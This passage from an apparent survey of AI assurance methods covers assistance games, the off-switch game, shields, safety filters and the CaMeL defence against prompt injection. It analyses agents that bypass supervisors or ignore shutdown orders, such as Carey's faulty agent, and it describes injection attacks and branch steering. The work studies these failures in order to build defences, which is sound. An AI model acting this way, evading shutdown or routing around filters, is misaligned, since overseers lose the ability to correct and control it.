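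A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers. Real people don't have that access, and would find it very hard to judge a candidate reward from its weights alone. Another problem is choosing when to interrupt a user with a question during a task.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design gets its evidence before the agent starts work. In an assistance game, the evidence comes from the user during the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward,

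R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ (theta) is the human's goal. Only the human can observe θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as the human acts. If the human's way of choosing actions is fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the goal, much as the escort vehicle's hidden state includes the pursuer's position. The idea dates from 2014 and 2016, when two groups published it under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL.

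If the supervisor twice steers the escort vehicle away from a bridge, a vehicle with a fixed reward will still head for the next one as soon as it regains control. In an assistance game, the vehicle treats the two corrections as evidence that the supervisor wants to avoid bridges, and it plans a route around the next one. It also has a reason to ask the supervisor if the likely improvement in its later choices outweighs the delay. It gains nothing by misleading the supervisor, because its reward depends on the supervisor's actual goal. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the preference training of language models, in which an unhelpful answer that misleads the rater still earns a high score.

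### The off-switch game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, point out that designing an agent to serve uncertain human preferences doesn't guarantee that people can control it, because control depends on whether the agent lets them switch it off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent this. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

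*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. The agent can take an action immediately, bypassing the user; switch itself off, for a payoff of zero; or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent and the user share the payoff, but only the user knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the escort vehicle is considering a shortcut that is worth +10 to the supervisor with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Taking it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the vehicle waits, and a well-informed supervisor vetoes the shortcut exactly when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A vehicle designed only to maximize the supervisor's expected utility will therefore let the supervisor use the veto, even if no rule requires it.

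In general, let U be the value of the action and π(U) the probability that the user lets it go ahead. The agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 6 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the user always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

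The advantage shrinks if the user makes mistakes or the agent becomes more certain. In the table below, a user who errs 10 per cent of the time vetoes one in ten good short cuts and approves one in ten bad ones. Dropping the short cut is worth 0 throughout.

| Probability that the short cut is good | Take it at once | Wait; user never errs | Wait; user errs 10% of the time | Wait; user errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
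|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 7.88 | 2% |

An unsure vehicle should wait even for a rather poor supervisor, but one that is 99 per cent sure should bypass a supervisor who errs more than about one time in fifty. Bypassing the supervisor is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler an off switch.

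They also derive a formula for the case where the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the gain from having a user whose choice depends on how good the action is. It grows with the agent's uncertainty and is zero if the user presses the switch at random. The second term is what the agent would lose on average if the switch operated at random. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a program that learns a person's taste from noisy comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. They find that the program has a reason to leave the switch alone only while it remains uncertain.

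An agent can be too uncertain about what its user wants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the incentive to defer disappears

People need an off switch most when the agent has misjudged what they want, but that is also when the argument for deference is weakest. Suppose the short cut is good with probability 0.6, but the vehicle estimates 0.99 because its prior is wrong. The supervisor errs 10 per cent of the time. The vehicle calculates that going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 8.89, so it goes ahead. In fact, going ahead is worth −2 on average and waiting is worth 4.6.

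In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes this objection with an example of a programming error. An agent chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In one agent out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human wants, so it ignores every order, including an order to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game is worth more than 2 to the human, no strategy can give the human a positive average result.

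If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command without weighing it up, the human can expect to gain 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any agent that does something else. However, a faulty agent will avoid the point where the command works if it can reach its goal another way. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes sound agents shut down too. A reward that exactly replaces what the agent loses by shutting down works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves the agent worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the agent even slightly better off. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module than on an entire prior being right.

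*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that an agent which cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it dodged an order that expressed them. In the off-switch game, the agent would therefore count a penalty for the bypass itself. A penalty of 2 would lower the value the overconfident vehicle places on going ahead from 9.7 to 7.7, so it would wait. This would help against a wrong estimate of the short cut, but not if the penalty had a sign error too.

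A correct prior and a perfectly rational user are still not enough if the agent has information that the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

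| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and veto on version 1.0, and together they earn 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, they earn 1.75. The best joint plan therefore includes bypassing the user. The escort vehicle is in a similar position whenever it has sensor reports that the supervisor has not seen. Garber and colleagues also prove that the obvious remedies, giving the user more information or the agent less, sometimes make the agent defer less often.

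Whether an unsure agent defers to its user depends on further conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the agent can learn about the user's wishes in some other way, it may do better to disable the off switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both calibrated uncertainty and the agent's other sources of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not learn what people actually prefer. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that it knows everything the user has observed.

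A supervisor cannot practically check most of these conditions from outside the vehicle. An incentive to defer seems worth having, since it does little harm when the agent's uncertainty is accurate, but relying on it as the only off switch would be rash.

### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, with ten types of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct action by either player earns a point, and each incorrect action loses one.

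A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because it gives the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

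The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions. Training also requires a simulated human. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real people's actions badly and built much faster than real people did. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions.

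The table shows how the simulated builder did alone, with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and with AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The builder's effort fell by 27 per cent, and the house was at least as complete. Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each of the two assistants and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections.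 When a builder broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

These results are good evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about a very large set of goals and reduce the work real people have to do, but they are weaker evidence about trust. Helpfulness ratings and action counts do not measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. The builders also had a complete blueprint of what they wanted, which the supervisor of an escort mission does not have.

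Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In each round the human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. A game with only ten goals and five actions for each player has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of strategies. The algorithms' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

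The guarantee covers goals that change from round to round, provided they do not change in response to what the players do. It holds only if the user also follows an algorithm and changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

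## Constraints, shields and safety filters

A supervisor who can't say exactly what they want from the escort vehicle can usually still name a few things it must never do, such as drive into the pursuer or through a barrier. Engineers can enforce these prohibitions in three ways. They can train the policy under a safety cost, so that the policy itself becomes cautious. They can install a shield, which works out the risk of each action and removes the unsafe ones before the agent chooses. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that replaces dangerous commands before they reach the brakes and steering.

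### Learning under a safety cost

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm, while they learn or afterwards. The most common approach gives the agent a cost as well as a reward and trains it with the methods for constrained MDPs described earlier.

The 2017 collision-avoidance controller by Kahn and colleagues, an early example of learned caution, slows the vehicle when the estimated risk goes up. To measure the controller's uncertainty, they trained several neural networks on different samples of the same driving data and compared their predictions. The predictions tended to vary more in unfamiliar scenes, and the controller treated a wider spread as extra risk. Suppose the average predicted chance of a collision is 2 per cent in each of two streets, with a spread of 1 percentage point in the first and 15 in the second.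 Adding the spread to the average gives 3 per cent and 17 per cent, so the controller would drive more slowly in the second street. The robots still collided while they learned, but mostly at speeds that did little damage.

This design does not guarantee a limit on harm. In their work on PROSH, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared several methods that learn under a safety limit on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. One standard method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, exceeded the limit on all six tasks.

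PROSH gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent chooses how much of the budget to reserve for what follows. A second network, trained only to keep risk low, estimates the least risk that could follow each action. If the agent's proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget, PROSH mixes in just enough of the safest action to bring the average risk back within it. For example, if the proposal's risk is 14, the safest action's is 6 and the budget is 10, the agent follows its own proposal half the time and takes the safest action the other half.

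On four of the tasks, PROSH stayed under the limit either throughout or after a few steps. On a task where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, PROSH stayed under the limit on average but earned less reward than two methods that exceeded it. Another method was consistently safe on that task but earned almost no reward.

The guarantee weakens as the second network's error grows. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the network's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an overshoot of 2, and an error of 0.1 allows 20. The bound may therefore be very loose early in training, when errors are large.

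### Shields

A shield usually avoids this problem by starting from a model of the world. The model needs only the features that matter for safety, which for the escort vehicle means the positions of the vehicle and the pursuer but not the fuel gauge. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a probabilistic shield that works as follows:

1. For every state s, compute V(s), the lowest probability of disaster that any policy could achieve from there. One way is to start with V = 1 in disaster states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly update each V(s) using its safest action until the numbers settle.
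2. Compute the risk of each action a by averaging over the states s′ it might lead to: risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
3. When the agent reaches s, allow only the actions whose risk is at most δ (delta), a threshold that the designer sets.
4. If no action passes, allow only the least risky.

The first two steps happen once, before training. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and the vehicle comes to a junction. Turning left carries a 2 per cent chance of an immediate ambush, and the safest driving after that leaves a 1 per cent chance of capture. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, which is below the threshold. Going straight carries a 1 per cent chance of an immediate ambush but leads into a valley where even the safest driving leaves a 5 per cent chance of capture. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, which is above the threshold, so the shield removes that option even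 though its immediate risk is lower.

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and then replaces an unsafe choice, for example with braking. Pranger and Könighofer point out that a post-shield works with any learning algorithm, whereas a pre-shield needs one that can accept a list of permitted actions. However, a post-shield can bias learning, because the agent proposes one action and experiences the result of another.

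They tested pre-shields in small grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In one world, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield assumed the worst about its movements. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary.

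In these worlds the assurance's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but the conditions were favourable. The software generated the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the two were guaranteed to match. Elsewhere, an engineer has to write the model, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their tool can handle only small state spaces.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the mission

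The risk in step 2 assumes that the agent will drive as safely as possible after the present action, but the agent may take another permitted risk at the next junction. If it accepts a 3 per cent chance of capture at each of five junctions, its overall chance of capture is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent, even though every action is within the threshold.

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that shields of the usual kind cannot always do both. An ideal shield exists if the permitted probability of disaster is zero, but for any limit between zero and one, some problems have none.

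The escort vehicle illustrates why. Suppose roadworks send it north on half of all missions and south on the other half. Each district has a short cut with a 6 per cent risk of capture and a detour with none, and the limit for the whole mission is 3 per cent. A policy that takes the short cut in only one district has an overall risk of 3 per cent, which is acceptable, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 6 per cent. When the vehicle is in the north and about to take the short cut, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done in the south. If it allows both short cuts, some policies will break the limit, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was safe.

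Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. For the escort vehicle, one such shield allows the northern short cut and blocks the southern one. They build these shields gradually from the agent's own behaviour. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and records the choices it blocks. Before the next episode, it is expanded to allow those blocked choices that keep the worst case within the limit.

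The table gives some of their results for agents in three simulated tasks. Each cell gives the probability of disaster, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The classical shield permits only the safest actions, and the local shield limits the extra risk of each action.

| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical shield | Local shield | Shield built during use |
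|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, agent ignores safety | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 4.7%; 84% |
| Large drone delivery, agent ignores safety | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |
| Slippery corridor, agent acts at random | 20% | 73.3% | 0%; 12% | 0%; 12% | 19.9%; 19% |

The local shield did not help in the first task and was as strict as the classical shield in the third. In the second, it was both safer and more permissive than the new shield, but a designer could not have relied on that. The new shields need more memory, though less than 500 megabytes in these tests, and the slowest still checked about 700 choices a second.

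A risk budget is another solution. Suppose the vehicle must declare its budget before the roadworks. If it reserves a 6 per cent risk for the north and none for the south, the shield can check that the average is 3 per cent and then hold the vehicle to its declaration. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets in this way and proves that, under certain assumptions, its shield admits every safe policy and blocks every unsafe one. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the agent now supplies information that an ordinary shield lacks.

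### Shields when the probabilities are unknown

The main purpose of that work is to build shields without knowing the transition probabilities. Suppose engineers have tried a particular turn 100 times in a simulator and the pursuer never appeared. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk, computed by the Clopper–Pearson method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs from zero to 3.6 per cent. The shield plans for the worst probabilities within such intervals, so a limit of 3 per cent would rule the turn out. After 1,000 trials without the pursuer appearing, the upper end falls to about 0.4 per cent. In practice the intervals must be wider than this, because all of them have to hold at once.

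They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shields met the required probability of safety in every test with enough data to build one. With few samples, the agents earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the samples increased, rewards approached those earned by agents using a shield with full knowledge. Agents whose shields relied on simple estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes.

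The results are encouraging, though each point rests on three training runs, with safety measured over 15 episodes. The method also requires data on every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A good simulator can supply that data, but the guarantee then applies to the simulation and may not hold on real roads.

### Simplex switches and safety filters

Run-time assurance leaves the agent's controller as it is and supervises its output. The classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the system until it nears the edge of the region from which the simple one could still recover, and then a switch hands control to the simple one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose designers backed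 up its new flight-control laws with older ones based on those of the 747.

A safety filter can make smaller corrections than a switch. One widely used design relies on a control barrier function h, which measures the margin of safety. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

minimise |u − u₀| over the available commands u, subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) h(present state).

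Here u₀ is the planner's command and s is a setting between 0 and 1. The filter changes the command as little as possible while preventing the margin from shrinking by more than a fraction s in one step. If the planner's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For h to be valid, every state in the safe set must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition.

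Suppose the escort vehicle is 18 metres from a barrier and travelling at 10 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², so from a speed of v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. A suitable margin is therefore

h = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the barrier. The margin is now 18 − 10 = 8 metres. The planner wants to hold its speed for another second, which would leave the vehicle 8 metres from the barrier and needing 10 to stop. The margin would be −2, so the filter has to intervene. The table shows the result for three settings if the planner keeps asking for a steady speed.

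| Setting s | Braking in the first second | Margin after one second | Braking in the second second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 m/s² | 0 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2.7 m/s² | 4 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 4.0 m/s² | 6.4 m | 3.5 m/s² |

With s = 1, the filter barely interferes at first but then has to brake as hard as it can, and the vehicle stops exactly at the barrier. With s = 0.2, it brakes earlier and more evenly. A supervisor might find the second vehicle easier to trust because it visibly responds to the barrier while there is still room to spare.

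Finding h is difficult. The formula above works for one vehicle on a straight road, but a machine with many interacting limits rarely has such a simple one. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) derives h from a safe set that engineers have already computed by other means. This h is 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the present state. The method applies to linear systems with convex limits, which include many motors but not a road network.

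They tried it on an electric motor whose controller issues a command every 150 microseconds. They solved the problem in advance for every case, so the filter only had to look up the solution among 127 regions, which took at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of s again gave earlier and smoother corrections. In a simulation of five linked pendulums, they computed a safe set in about a second, while an older method had not finished after 24 hours. The filter also brought the pendulums back when they started outside the safe set. Filters that check only for a boundary crossing do not guarantee this recovery.

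Other filters don't use h and instead look for an escape route at run time. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) use a filter that predicts where the planner's command would take the vehicle, then samples many sequences of later commands from that point. If at least one sequence avoids a collision and ends with the vehicle stopped, the filter passes the command and stores the sequence as a backup. If every sample fails, the filter carries out the stored backup. Provided the model is correct and the first command passes, the vehicle always has a safe way to stop. The sequences must cover more time than the vehicle needs to stop under maximum braking.

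The filter also limits how often it intervenes needlessly. If more than 5 per cent of the sequences in the sampling distribution were safe, 100 independent samples would all fail less than 0.6 per cent of the time. An intervention is therefore good evidence that safe sequences are rare in that distribution. Safe sequences may still exist outside it, such as a path through a narrow gap that the sampler seldom generates. To reduce this problem, Park and colleagues use a sampler that spreads its samples over several escape routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

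### Limiting how far a new policy departs from an old one

Sometimes engineers have no model of the danger but do have a policy with an acceptable record. They have also trained a new policy that promises more reward and that nobody has tried. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from the old policy to decide how much of the new one to let through. In situation x, the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

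min(π_new(a | x), β π_old(a | x)).

The agent behaves like the old policy when the cap β is very low, and it behaves like the new policy when β is high enough. Suppose the old policy takes a fast road on 10 per cent of missions and a slow road on the rest. The new policy takes the fast road on 80 per cent. The agent then takes the fast road on 20 per cent of missions with β = 0.5, on 50 per cent with β = 2, and on 80 per cent with β = 8 or more.

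To choose β, the method reweights the old records. Suppose that in 1,000 missions under the old policy, the vehicle was captured on 10 of the 100 fast runs and 9 of the 900 slow ones. With β = 0.5, the agent would take the fast road twice as often as before, so each fast run counts double and each slow run counts 0.89 times. That gives 28 captures per 1,000 missions. The method then adds an imaginary capture for the next mission and gives it the largest weight, 2, so the total is 30 in 1,002, or 2.99 per cent. If the supervisor accepts 3 per cent, β = 0.5 passes. The algorithm starts from the most cautious value and works upwards, stopping before the first value that fails.

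The simpler method of estimating the risk of many mixtures and picking the least conservative one that looks acceptable tends to select mixtures whose risk has been underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps the expected loss within the chosen limit, apart from an excess that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. The exact weights take too much computing, so in practice the researchers approximate them.

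In one experiment, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, with some choices off limits. The method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent while the program's predictions improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80 per cent. When the permitted share was set above 60 per cent, the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

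A captured passenger is a much worse harm than wasted trials, so an escort service would need a tolerance below 60 per cent. The guarantee is an average over situations, so it does not show that a particular mission is safe. If the pursuer changes tactics, the old records may be misleading, and engineers would have to recalibrate the method.

### Is a run-time filter integral?

A filter is integral by the earlier definition because removing it changes what the vehicle does, even though the filter does not change the learned policy.

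The case is stronger if the filter is in place during training. A vehicle that always brakes in time because of its filter never experiences a crash, so its policy may never learn to brake. Pranger and Könighofer report a similar effect as an advantage, since their agent could concentrate on reaching the goal while the shield dealt with the adversary. Without its shield, that agent might be more dangerous than one trained without one. PROSH takes the shield's corrections into account when it adjusts the policy during training, so the policy and shield develop together.

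Engineers can usually remove a safety filter from a policy that trained without one and get the old behaviour back. If the policy trained with the filter, removing or loosening it leaves the vehicle with behaviour that nobody has tested.

### How shields and filters fail

Most of the guarantees above depend on a correct model. In the braking example, suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². With s = 1, the filter still brakes gently for the first second. The vehicle then needs 14 metres to stop and has about 8, so it hits the barrier at nearly 6 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. With s = 0.2, the filter commands more braking than the road allows, but early enough for the vehicle to stop about a metre short. The cautious setting gives some protection against a wrong model, although that protection is not guaranteed to be enough.

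A sensor fault can mislead both the planner and the filter. If the range sensor reads 23 metres when the barrier is 18 metres away, the computed margin is 13 instead of 8. With s = 1, the filter passes the command to hold speed, and a second later the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Designers can guard against such errors by assuming the worst, but this quickly becomes restrictive. In the large drone task, the classical shield allowed only 16 per cent of the choices made by the agent that ignored safety, although a limit of 20 per cent left room for many more. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe an obstacle that can move one cell at a time. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grids.

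Shields that wait until the last moment have the opposite problem. Jin and colleagues note that these shields can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region, which engineers call chattering. The escort vehicle's planner speeds up as soon as the filter releases it, and the filter brakes again. A Simplex switch can flick back and forth in the same way unless it keeps the complex controller off until the vehicle is well inside the safe region. A lower s in the barrier condition also smooths the approach to the edge, but it slows the vehicle sooner.

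A shield can also keep an agent safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid, then put new obstacles on its usual path. A plain shield replaced every unsafe move with a stop, so the agent halted in front of the obstacles and stayed there.

Their predictive shield intervenes earlier. If the agent's policy would become unsafe within the next N steps, the program makes a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how good each action is. It simulates moves from nearby cells with the shield active, updates the copy and picks an action from it. With N = 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps. With N = 1, it reached the goal by paths averaging 6 per cent longer than the shortest. With N = 2, the excess fell to about 5 per cent, but computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. To escape any remaining loops, the agent also makes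 occasional random moves, which the shield still checks.

Looking ahead did not always help. In a second grid, a closed gate opened at the third time step. The agent with the plain shield waited at the gate and finished in the shortest possible time, while the agent with the predictive shield was about 6 per cent slower. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better, but the plain shield would have kept the agent waiting.

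### Fixing a language model's plan before it reads untrusted data

A language-model agent chooses which software tools to call, such as those that read files or send email. Its typical hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Engineers cannot write a barrier function for prompt injection, because no formula measures how close a paragraph is to making the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

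CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates planning from reading instead. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The assistant must look in the meeting notes for Bob's address and the name of the document. It works as follows:

1. A privileged language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address and the file name, fetch the file and send it.
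2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the two items. It has no access to any tools.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy may allow an email only if its recipient already has permission to read the attachment.

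An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads it. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The check before sending is meant to catch this, and the system can then refuse or ask the user.

The fixed plan is integral to the agent in much the same sense as a trained-in constraint, because it determines how the agent decides. The check on tool calls is closer to a run-time filter. With both in place to guarantee security, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. It also used between two and three times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

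Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover because their later steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks the assistant to carry out whatever an email requests, the planner cannot write the program without knowing what the email says. Someone also has to write the security policies, and if a policy requires confirmation too often, users may start approving everything. CaMeL also does not prevent an attacker from corrupting the content of an answer. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model give a false summary of a document, because that requires no forbidden tool call.

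Planning in advance reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write the whole procedure beforehand, including branches for what the screen might show. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. It is still vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering. An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still change what appears on the screen, so that the agent follows a branch written for a different situation.

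## Decision rules and reasoning that people can read

A shield lets the supervisor know which actions the escort vehicle will avoid, but not how it chooses among the rest. A readable decision rule would show how it chooses. CaMeL has something close to one, because its planner writes a short program before the assistant acts, and a user could read the program and object to a step.

### The same tree as explanation and as policy

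Suppose engineers have a neural network that drives the escort vehicle well, and a small decision tree that agrees with it at 95 per cent of junctions. If the network drives and the engineers use the tree only to explain the turns, the explanation is wrong at one junction in twenty, and the supervisor can't tell which one. If the tree drives instead, its explanations are always correct, but the vehicle departs from the network's choice at one junction in twenty, and some of those turns will probably be worse.

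Only the second arrangement is an integral assurance, but its tree earns less reward than the network would have.

A tree for the escort vehicle might look like this:

- Is the chance that the pursuer is on the road ahead above 5 per cent?
  - If yes, has any side road been free of alarms for two minutes?
    - If yes, take that side road.
    - If no, turn back.
  - If no, is the exit within three junctions?
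    - If yes, go straight on.
    - If no, take the turning with the most sensors.

If the vehicle unexpectedly turns back, the supervisor can trace the decision to two answers in the tree. The supervisor can also check the tree for faults before the mission. This tree treats a road with broken sensors as free of alarms, and none of its branches ends in waiting. An engineer could add a question about whether the sensors work, which would change how the vehicle drives.

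One part of the tree, the 5 per cent test, remains opaque because it uses the vehicle's belief about the pursuer. The supervisor can't see from the tree how the software arrived at that belief.

### Distilling a network into a tree

Fast algorithms exist for fitting a tree to labelled examples, so researchers often train a neural network first and use it to label examples for the tree. They call this distillation. The network is the expert and the tree is the student. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out a procedure that covers the main variants:

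1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning until it earns a high reward.
2. Run the expert on the task and record the states it visits.
3. Label each state with the action the expert would take there.
4. Weight each state by how much a mistake there would cost.
5. Fit a small tree to the weighted examples.
6. Run the tree on the task, record the states it visits, add them to the collection and go back to step 3.

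A single round, without the return to step 3, is behaviour cloning. The repeated version with equal weights is DAgger, and with unequal weights it is Q-DAgger.

The sixth step matters because the student tree's mistakes can take it to places the expert never goes. If the expert never enters dead ends, a tree trained only on the expert's records has no example of how to get out of one it enters by mistake. DAgger runs the tree and, when it enters a dead end, adds the action the expert would take there to the next round of examples.

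The weight in Q-DAgger is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expert's long-run value in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and then following the expert, and the minimum is over all actions. It is the loss from the worst possible mistake. At a quiet crossroads, the expert's choice might be worth 600 and the worst alternative 590, which gives a weight of 10. At a junction near the pursuer, the figures might be 400 and −1,200, which gives 1,600.

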